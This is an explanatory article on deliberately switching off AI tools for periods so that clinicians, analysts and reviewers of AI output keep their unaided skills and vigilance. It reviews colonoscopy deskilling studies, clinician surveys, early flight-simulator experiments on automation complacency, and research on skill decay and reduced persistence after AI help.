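# Periodically withholding AI assistance from clinicians, analysts and reviewers of AI output

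## What it means to withhold AI assistance, and why anyone proposes it

Withholding AI assistance means deliberately switching off an AI tool for a limited time so that the person who normally uses it does the task alone. Most proposals to do this periodically come from medicine, where software now reads images and suggests diagnoses. The same idea has been proposed for accountants and other analysts, software engineers, and reviewers of AI output, whose job is to accept, correct or reject what an AI has produced. Proponents worry that people who rely on a tool every day get worse at working without it and at noticing when it is wrong.

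During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist slowly draws a camera on a flexible tube back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Computer-aided detection software (CADe) analyses the live image and marks suspected lesions on the screen. At the four Polish centres in Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the software was switched on or off automatically on randomly chosen dates, so the doctors could not choose when to use it. On days without AI assistance, they had the same instrument and the same kind of patient, but no markers on the screen.

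Those off days were part of ACCEPT, a randomised trial in Norway, Poland and Spain, and were not introduced to protect doctors' skills. According to Clínic Barcelona's *Artificial intelligence in Colonoscopy for canCEr PrevenTion (ACCEPT)*, the trial compares whole days of colonoscopy with and without AI to find out whether the software raises detection in ordinary screening programmes. The off days also allowed a before-and-after comparison of the doctors themselves. In Poland, the share of colonoscopies without the software that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss once the software was removed. The Polish drop prompted most of the calls for AI-off sessions, which are planned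 periods of real or simulated work with the AI disabled. It is an awkward basis for those calls, because the Polish doctors were already working without the software in nearly half of the colonoscopies counted after its introduction (648 of 1,382).

### The terms

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task with the AI switched off, such as how well a driver crosses a city without a satnav. *Aided performance* is how well the person and the AI do the task together, such as how well the driver makes the same trip with the satnav on.

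An AI model's own accuracy is a different measure from clinicians' performance with or without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. A hospital that knew only the model's score would have misjudged how well its doctors would do with the tool and would not have known how well they could do without it. Sánchez concludes that aided and unaided performance must be measured directly.

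*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill the person once had. The usual example, which also appears in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), is a driver who used to know the way but no longer does after years of using GPS.

*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. It is like learning to drive with the satnav on from the first lesson and never forming a mental map of the town. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people can perform well because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI" without developing any of their own. The distinction from deskilling matters in practice because a refresher session assumes that the person once had the skill.

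*Mis-skilling* is learning a wrong habit or judgement from faulty AI output. For example, a language learner might pick up a false idiom from a translation app and keep using it after deleting the app. Tyler Berzin listed adopting an AI's errors among his worries, alongside deskilling, in an October 2025 essay in *The Lancet*, extracts of which were printed by the health-information forum HIFA (2025). Unless somebody corrects the mistake, practising without AI may do little to undo it, or may even give the person more practice at it.

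*Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An example of the second error is sending a letter with "form" typed for "from" because the spell checker did not underline it.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, compared it in The Hospitalist to a driver paying less attention in a car with self-driving features. The definition includes the error rate because light checking is sometimes reasonable. Checking one output in fifty is sensible if the tool errs once in a million cases, but reckless if it errs once in ten.

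Withholding AI assistance reveals deskilling and never-skilling, but not automation bias or complacency, which can appear only when people are using the AI and can affect even those whose skills are intact.

### How many health workers are worried

In a widely quoted survey, 77% of US physicians and 70% of US nurses said they worry about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Lenharo reported these figures in *Nature* in June 2026, citing Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients from online panels on 11–14 March 2026. Among the patients, 68% shared the concern. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference products, including the database UpToDate, so it has a commercial interest in doctors distrusting unverified AI answers.

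With samples of that size, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the doctors and 7 for the nurses, even if the panels are treated as random samples, so the gap between the professions could easily be chance. The published chart also gives only one "concerned" figure for each group, so readers can't tell mild unease from alarm. The report prints the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?" A doctor could answer that with colleagues or the next generation in mind, so "worried about losing their skills" is a slightly stronger reading than the question supports.

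A larger poll, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, had similar results. Of the 1,692 physicians surveyed in January and February 2026, 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and concern was higher among those in their first ten years of practice. The 88% is not comparable with the smaller poll's headline number because it includes the mildly concerned.

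Rapid growth in doctors' use of AI helps explain why deskilling has become a concern now. In the Wolters Kluwer surveys, the share of doctors using AI several times a day at work rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, and the share who had never used it at work fell from 43% to 9%. It is less clear what the concern covers, because the press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes deskilling as over-reliance that reduces both clinicians' skills and their ability to spot inaccuracies independently, which are two different problems. In the same survey, 73% of clinicians said they were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without looking anything up. Since 74% worry about deskilling, at least 47% must hold both views. Clinicians can consistently hold both if they fear a loss that has not happened yet, which is a reason not to treat the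 survey as evidence that skills have declined.

### Practice, attention and measurement

Proposals for sessions without AI tend to conflate three purposes: maintaining people's skills, getting them to watch for the AI's errors again, and measuring what they can still do on their own. A session designed for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

Keeping a skill takes repeated practice on cases hard enough to stretch the person, with feedback on what they missed. An ordinary working day with the AI off provides repetition but little feedback, because an endoscopist who misses a polyp usually gets no sign of it at the time. Recorded or simulated cases with known answers provide better feedback and put no patient at risk. The session also has to exercise the part of the job that the AI has taken over, which for computer-aided detection (CADe) is finding polyps, not removing them. Judging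 whether the practice worked requires measuring how well the person later performs without the AI.

Restoring attention is a different purpose, because the benefit comes after the AI is back on. The idea comes from a laboratory experiment in which ten minutes of manual control made people better at catching an automated system's failures afterwards. If something like that holds at work, a session could be short, and its timing within a long stretch of aided work would matter more than the number of cases it included. Although the aim is to help people catch machine errors, AI-off time contains none, so a person can spend a whole day unaided and get no practice in rejecting a false marker. An employer who wants that practice would leave the AI on and use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the work to test whether the reviewer catches them.

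It is unclear which of these two remedies the Polish doctors would have needed. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like in a few months. Bhuta suggested in The Hospitalist that if AI had harmed their polyp detection, it had done so by conditioning them to look less actively. If so, more practice in recognising polyps would not address the problem.

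Withholding AI to measure unaided performance has the strictest requirements. The cases should be the normal mix, since choosing hard ones would lower the score. Nobody should coach the person during the session, and the person should not choose which days count. Working through difficult cases with a tutor may be excellent practice, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about how the doctor performs alone.

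Measuring a skill also takes many cases. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in a true proportion *p* of patients, the rate observed over *n* colonoscopies has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For *p* = 25% and *n* = 100, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the observed rate would fall between about 16% and 34% in 95 out of 100 such samples. Bhuta made the same point about the Polish data, saying that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a set. An endoscopist who did eight colonoscopies on one AI-off day a month would need about a year to reach 100. One day a month might be plenty for maintaining a skill, but it is almost useless for testing it in the short run.

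Another limit of AI-off days in a clinic is that they measure only how doctors perform when they know no help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues note that endoscopists can't be blinded to whether CADe is running, because its markers are visible on the screen. AI-off days therefore don't measure how doctors perform when the software is running but misses something, and that performance may well be worse.

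### Who has called for AI-off sessions

Omer Ahmad of University College London made the first prominent call for periodically withholding AI, in a comment that *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published alongside the Polish study in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, he recommended guidelines for monitoring performance, educational programmes and regular practice sessions without AI. He also said that there was no simple solution, and asked for high-quality crossover studies, in which the same doctors work both with and without the software. He called the Polish result the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. According to The Hospitalist, his declared consultancy fees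 include payments from Olympus and Medtronic. Both companies sell polyp-detection software, so any bias from those ties would presumably have made him less likely to give this warning.

The journal's December 2025 issue carried two letters that took the idea further. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (which has the same title as the study it answers), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) give the nearest thing to a standard definition. They describe "AI-off practice" as "periods of routine work or simulation with the AI system disabled", with the aim of maintaining unaided detection skills. They propose it only for that purpose. To measure performance, they want hospitals to audit results with and without AI as separate indicators. To catch the AI's errors, they recommend training in AI literacy and interfaces that show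 the software's uncertainty and the visual basis of its cues.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, argued that doctors using AI start looking for the software's markings instead of polyps, and that a trainee who works this way may never develop the search pattern of a good endoscopist (never-skilling). They cited an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' gaze travelled less over the bowel wall when the AI was on. They called for periodic AI-off sessions in which fellows (doctors in specialist training) build their skills without the technology, together with structured assessments of competence and teaching modules on easily missed lesions.

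Neither letter gives a frequency or length for the sessions, or cites a trial in which such sessions preserved skills. Levartovsky and Kopylov acknowledge that the training guidelines now in preparation rest on scarce evidence. In a more cautious reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study hypothesis-generating and said that the field should first determine whether the effect is real and, if it is, work out how to counter it. In 2026 Mori told Lenharo that there was still "no established solution against deskilling". Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported in October that some hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

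The letter-writers also differ on how bad it is to lose a skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov want training programmes to act urgently. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to other things, perhaps exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a lesion. They see no harm in this so long as institutions preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. By that standard, a hospital shouldn't schedule AI-off time for every skill that AI affects, so it needs a way to choose which skills to include.

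*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, who recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications. His account is a fair warning against preserving skills out of habit. But the skill became dispensable only because the newer techniques improved enough to handle those complications, and before then a surgeon who could not open an abdomen would have been a danger to some patients.

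## The experiment behind the idea: ten minutes of manual control

The evidence that a short spell without automation helps people catch a machine's errors comes from flight-simulation experiments in the early 1990s. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America in Washington ran them with funding from the US Navy and NASA. NASA already classified some aircraft incidents under "complacency", but Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) noted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that the term was poorly defined. They believed they were the first to measure the effect of complacency on missed failures.

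### How people stopped watching the gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Their main task was to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick and switch pumps to hold the fuel tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, a program monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed.

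The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, on 24 adults, describes how the gauges worked. In every ten-minute block there were 16 malfunctions, in which a needle shifted away from its usual centre. If the program caught one, a red light came on and the program corrected it within four seconds. If the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. After that the malfunction disappeared, so someone who overlooked it had no obvious way of finding out.

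For some participants the program caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For others it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging program were catching far fewer of its misses than people with the alternating one. A later summary in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a Navy collection of papers, puts the detection rate with the unchanging program at about 32%. The same people caught more than 75% of malfunctions when they did the gauge task by hand.

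People caught the program's misses very efficiently when the gauges were their only task. They could see the malfunctions, so the trouble came from having other things to do. More surprisingly, people whose program missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were no more watchful than those whose program missed 2.

Experience helped only partly. In a comparison in Morrison's collection, eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% of the malfunctions the program missed when it was on. They did better than the twelve non-pilots, but their performance declined in the same way.

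### Giving the task back

If long stretches of automation make people watch less, an obvious remedy is to break up those stretches. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this with the same three tasks over three 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive task allocation* means moving a task between person and machine during work, on a schedule or when performance drops. In this experiment, only the task of watching the engine gauges moved. Participants did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand throughout.

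One group took the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of performance, and then returned them to the program. The researchers called this "model-based" allocation because the timing came from a general model of when people monitor badly. In a "performance-based" group, people took the gauges back only if their monitoring up to that point had fallen below a set criterion. A comparison group left the program on throughout.

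In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the problems the program missed. Afterwards, both groups that had a period of manual control caught significantly more than the comparison group. The team had already published figures for this design in Morrison's collection, from 18 people who were not pilots. The groups there caught about 35% of the missed problems before the manual period, and the two groups that could be given the gauges back averaged about 62% after it.

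Another paper in the collection, by Brian Hilburn and three co-authors, compares the groups in the first ten minutes after the program came back on. People in the manual-spell groups caught 60% of the program's failures, against roughly 30% in the comparison group. Hilburn's paper describes four sessions instead of three, but the two papers agree on the size of the effect. The effect is large for ten minutes of manual work, though people in the manual-spell groups still missed about two in five failures.

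The benefit also faded as the gap between the groups narrowed over the remaining blocks, Hilburn and co-authors found. Morrison and two colleagues write in a summary that monitoring declined at about the same rate as it had at the start. The researchers therefore returned the gauges to manual control twice, in the middle of the second session and again in the middle of the third. Detection was significantly better after these returns than before them. The team suggested choosing the interval between manual spells based on the level of monitoring required, with higher standards needing more frequent spells.

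Switching too often probably hurts performance. In another of Hilburn's experiments, the joystick task switched in and out of automation between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes, and performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The decline seemed smaller when people chose when to switch. Those results were preliminary, and the switches were minutes apart, so we can infer little from them about a monthly AI-off day.

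### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Scheduled and performance-triggered returns to manual control produced about the same benefit, but the experiment was a weak test of whether they differ. It had 18 people in three groups, or about six per group if the split was even. Hilburn and co-authors give the trigger as a detection rate below 57%. The average before the manual spell was about 35%, so most people in the triggered group probably fell below the threshold and returned to monitoring the gauges manually. If so, the two groups received nearly the same treatment.

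The practical difference between a trigger and a schedule is much larger outside a laboratory. The experimenters had programmed every malfunction, so they knew exactly how many each person had missed. A hospital usually doesn't know which polyps its doctors overlooked, and an accounting firm doesn't know which of the AI's mistakes its staff missed. A schedule can be used without that information, which a trigger requires and might get from deliberately planted errors, but it also interrupts people who are monitoring well.

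### Why a manual spell might help

The reason for the improvement is still unsettled. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the effects of returning control as well understood empirically but lacking a strong psychological theory, and offers a computer simulation of human performance to provide one.

Attention seems the most likely explanation. Someone busy with a joystick and fuel pumps has little reason to look at the gauges while a program is monitoring them. When the program is off for ten minutes, the person has to start checking them again, and the habit could last for a while after the program returns. This fits both the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do and the gradual fading of the benefit. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also gives attention a central role. It reports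 that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) concludes from the 1996 experiment that people can't simply forget a fully automated task, because they still have to monitor it.

If this account is right and people look at the gauges more, they should look at something else less. Yet in the 1992 report, people with the alternating program caught many more failures without doing any worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, perhaps because they had attention to spare. This is only indirect evidence either way, because that experiment varied the program's reliability and included no period of manual control in the middle.

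Manual control might instead refresh a person's picture of how the system normally behaves, so that odd readings stand out. This explanation is less convincing for engine gauges, since a malfunction looked the same throughout. It is more plausible for fuel management, where whether a pump should be running depends on how full the tanks are. Morrison and two colleagues reported that a manual spell improved monitoring more for changing tasks of this kind, as the explanation would predict. Judging whether an AI's diagnosis fits a patient is arguably more like managing fuel than monitoring a gauge.

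Manual control may also make people trust the program less when they return to it, because doing the job by hand shows them how often malfunctions occur and how easy they are to miss. The 1992 report uses the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that people form when they first encounter a device and that hardens each time they encounter it in the same way. A period of manual control could break that routine. But people with the worse program weren't more watchful, which suggests that seeing failures isn't enough to make people suspicious.

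The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because the comparison group carried on without interruption. No group got a ten-minute rest, a warning about missed failures or a different task. Some of the benefit may have come from the interruption itself, or from participants inferring that the experimenters cared about the gauges. This matters when designing AI-off sessions, because if manual control works by reducing trust, showing people their own missed errors might work as well with the AI left on.

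### Later tests

The team found the same benefit in experienced pilots, who detected significantly more failures after a scheduled period of manual control than pilots who had none. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn later reported a more elaborate test in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), a volume of conference papers. They had 24 pilots fly a one-hour simulation that was demanding at the start and end and easy in the middle. Eight pilots took over the engine display from the automation for ten minutes in the easy phase and had an automatic altitude hold during the demanding phases. Another eight had the altitude hold in the easy phase and the manual work during the demanding phases. The remaining eight had neither.

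Pilots whose manual spell came in the easy phase caught significantly more automation failures, and the advantage lasted through the final 20 minutes. Those who took over the engine display when they were already busy did no better than pilots with no manual spell. Timing evidently mattered, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the manual spell, because in the last 20 minutes the successful group also had the altitude hold, which left them more attention for the engines.

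A larger attempt to reproduce the basic result failed. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 60 people to five groups using either the original simulator software or a newer version. Some groups used old cathode-ray screens to match the original conditions. Four groups took over the monitoring task manually halfway through, and one did not. The period of manual control had no significant effect, although monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the software. Mouloua, one of the original researchers, co-wrote this study.

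A non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect, and only one of the five groups had no period of manual control. Still, the original benefit was large enough that a study of this size should have had a fair chance of detecting it. Proponents of AI-off sessions should treat the ten-minute effect as a promising laboratory result that may depend on details of the display and task.

Tests with decision aids, which recommend what to do, had a different aim. Scerbo and Mouloua's volume describes one in which air traffic controllers used software that worked out the best descent paths for aircraft. Physiological measures showed a lower workload when controllers had the software only in heavy traffic than when they had it all the time or only in light traffic. This supports choosing carefully when to provide help, but it doesn't show that time without the software made controllers better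 at spotting its bad advice.

### From engine gauges to clinics and offices

The 1996 experiment followed people for only 40 minutes of work after the manual spell, so it concerns attention and can't show whether time without automation preserves a skill over months. The participants had learned the tasks only for the experiment, so they had no long-established skill to lose. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten-minute blocks with and without automation, and they performed as well by hand after the automated blocks as before them. Monitoring can evidently lapse while the ability to do the task stays intact. Pilots practise flying by hand for a different purpose, to keep a skill for years.

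The task was also much simpler than most knowledge work. Participants could spot a displaced needle at a glance and respond to it with one keypress. A doctor checking a diagnosis or a reviewer of AI output may look at a mistake and not recognise it, because recognising it takes knowledge and several minutes of reasoning. Paying more attention would help them only if they could already tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

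The program's failure rate also matters, because working by hand means giving up everything the program would have caught. For a rough calculation, suppose 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes and people catch 75% of them by hand. With the program on, before a manual spell, they catch 35% of the malfunctions it misses. For the 40 minutes after the spell, they catch 62%. These rates come from different groups of people, and the 99% program in the last row is hypothetical.

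| Share of malfunctions the program catches | Missed per 10 minutes before the manual spell | Missed during the 10-minute spell | Missed per 10 minutes afterwards | Net effect over all 50 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 56% (9 of 16) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 8.1 fewer missed |
| 87.5% (14 of 16) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 more missed |
| 99% | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 3.7 more missed |

With the poor program, the manual spell brings a net benefit immediately. With the better one, people miss 2.7 more malfunctions during the spell and only 2.2 fewer afterwards. If the program caught 99%, ten minutes by hand would cause almost four extra misses and prevent only a fraction of one. The balance would change if a single missed failure were catastrophic, or if the benefit lasted much longer than 40 minutes. Using recorded or simulated cases for the manual spell would avoid the extra misses, but the participants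 in these experiments regained their attention by doing the live task, and we don't know whether practice on a recording would have the same effect.

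## How working with AI can lower performance without it

In the cockpit experiments, people stopped watching the gauges closely but could still do the job by hand. People who work with AI for months may not keep that ability. Their unaided performance could fall because a skill fades without practice, because they get used to searching less carefully, or because they give up sooner when the help is removed. They may also fail to notice the decline, and so have no reason to address it. Switching the AI off would help with some of these four problems much more than others.

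*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, offers an exact definition of the loss. Its "skilling effect", λ, is a difference between two averages:

λ = (quality of unaided decisions after repeated AI assistance) − (quality of the same people's unaided decisions if they had never had AI assistance)

A negative λ means that people now perform worse without AI than they would if they had never used it, because they either lost a skill (deskilling) or failed to gain one (never-skilling). How well they would perform if they had never used AI may differ from how well they performed before they started.

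When people are still learning, a before-and-after comparison can show improvement even if AI has slowed their learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked alone at first and again at the end. In the 20 minutes between, two of the three groups could click to have AI reveal the correct place of one object, for a small deduction of points that was lower in one group than the other. By the end, people without AI had gained 1.95 correct placements per minute, and the AI group with the lower deduction had gained 1.32. The difference gives an estimate of λ of about −0.6, which could well be due to chance. But that AI group also took significantly longer over each final puzzle than people without AI (112 seconds against 92) and was no more accurate.

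### Skills fade without practice

Psychologists studied the decay of unused skills long before AI. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) uses a meta-analysis that pooled 189 data points from 53 studies, and fits the losses to a curve:

loss after *t* days = *A*(1 − e^(−*mt*))

Here *A* is the eventual loss and *m* sets the speed. Half of the eventual loss happens in about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. On that curve, someone who stops using a cognitive skill reaches about 10% of the eventual loss in a week, 35% in a month and 73% in three months. We can't work out *A* for a particular job from these half-lives. They also come from skills that people had stopped using. Someone working with AI usually still does part of the task, so their skills probably decline more slowly.

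The faster decay of cognitive skills is consistent with an older experiment on airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, summarised in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024). The pilots had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers flying with a high level of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and recognising instrument failures. Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI assistants may damage skills more than an autopilot does, because they take over the judgement itself. They were reasoning from other kinds of automation, since in 2024 they knew of no research on whether AI assistants affect their users' skills.

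*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. The analysis covers far more time than any experiment, but it is observational. The students were also still learning, so much of the decline may be never-skilling, meaning that they did not acquire the skills in the first place.

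Recent practice seems to protect a skill better than long experience does. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* reports that how well pilots fly by hand correlates far more closely with how much they have done it lately than with their total experience or the time since their training. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more, so the correlation doesn't prove that practice is the cause. The same paper describes a three-year study in which people's spatial memory declined in proportion to their use of satellite navigation. The heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which makes it more likely that the navigation caused the decline.

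Decay is a weak explanation for the Polish colonoscopy result, since those doctors never stopped practising unaided.

### People search less when they expect help

Researchers noticed this problem with earlier software for reading mammograms. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues had 52 non-experts search 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer. In one condition they worked without the software, and in the other they searched first and the software then marked suspicious areas. Eye tracking of 48 participants showed that their unaided search covered significantly less of the image when they knew the marks would follow. Even so, they found about as many of the clusters that the software failed to mark as they did when working without it.

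*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* disputes that searching first is a flawed arrangement. In its experiments, people who searched an image before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start. This comparison was between two ways of using the software, so a first search could still be less thorough than a fully unaided one and yet lead to a better final answer than seeing the marks from the start.

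Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of ten novices and eleven experienced staff as they watched 29 colonoscopy clips. Each person saw the clips twice, three weeks apart, once with markers from a commercial polyp detection system and once without. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and twelve contained only false alarms. With the software on, the median distance that viewers' eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm, or 6.5%. In the clips without polyps, where people have to keep searching, it fell by 10.6%. Viewers also mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six clips with the software, up from four without it.

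The reduced searching did not make them miss more polyps. They found a median of 16 of the 17 with or without the software, so the clips were probably too easy to reveal any harm. They were also watching videos rather than steering the camera. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, a completed Radboud University Medical Center study of endoscopists' gaze during live colonoscopies on 52 patients, could provide a more realistic test.

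Newer studies of radiologists have found effects in opposite directions. In July 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* on 12 breast-screening radiologists who read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. With AI, they looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on the suspicious areas. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Searching less was evidently efficient when the AI pointed to the right places.

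*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of chest X-rays, found the opposite. Simulated AI boxes increased the share of the lungs that three radiologists looked at by about 10 percentage points. But all three read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity may have shortened the second reading. The gaze analysis also covered only images where the box was correct. When reading with AI, one radiologist missed 10 of the 12 nodules in images where no box appeared, compared with 4 of the same 12 when reading without AI. With three readers, this is little more than an anecdote, but it shows how searching less could matter when the AI is wrong.

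None of these experiments tested whether people keep searching less after the AI is removed. Macnamara and colleagues assume that automation bias and complacency disappear without the automation. If so, an endoscopist on an AI-off day would search the whole bowel wall again, get a normal score, and go back to searching less when the AI returned the next morning.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a lasting effect of writing essays with AI. They recorded the brain's electrical activity in 54 people through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Each participant wrote three essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions is linked, and struggled to quote their own essays. Eighteen people then wrote a fourth essay with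 the conditions swapped. When those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start.

This is weak evidence that AI lowers unaided performance. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They also object that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how it corrected for them, and that the paper contradicts itself on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. People wrote the fourth essay on a topic they had already covered, so familiarity could explain their lower brain activity. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green noted that connectivity also rose in people who switched from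 no tools to ChatGPT, the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna cautioned in the same article that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, and that the study can't show what habitual chatbot use does to thinking.

### People give up sooner when the help disappears

The evidence on persistence is much better. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar, where typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the same three problems alone. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions, five with the AI and three without. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so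 pressing "skip" meant choosing not to try.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control | Solved, of those attempted: AI group / control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact of how participants were screened. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. They dropped 43 of 163 people from the control group and very few from the AI group, which left the control group stronger. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided pretest instead. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points but remained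 significant, while the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, however, skipping rose significantly.

The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows that people who had used AI did worse even on the problems they attempted, which suggests that giving up only partly explains their lower performance. The control group had just worked through all the practice problems themselves, with corrections, so the AI group had probably also missed some useful practice.

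How people used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised, although the groups had similar pretest scores.

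A newer experiment found no clear harm from an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave fraction problems to 704 people in the UK. The assistant otherwise offered only guidance, and fewer than 40% of people with the basic version ever requested a full answer. On a later unaided test, that group scored 62%, against 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. People who requested more full answers did worse on the test. Polyp-detection software marks the screen unprompted, so doctors who use it can't limit their reliance by requesting less help.

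Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI finishes a task in seconds, people expect the task to take less time, and unaided work starts to feel like more effort. That is plausible, but their test ended after three problems. Persistence might recover within ten minutes or keep falling with daily use. Clinicians also can't skip a patient as easily as an online volunteer skips a fraction problem, so they might search more hastily instead.

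### People may not notice the decline

Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI can hide the loss of a skill from the person losing it. A surgeon who operates with an AI assistant may take her continued success as proof that her own skills are intact, whereas one who stops operating knows her skills are declining. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a related mechanism, in which fluent, instant answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their own understanding.

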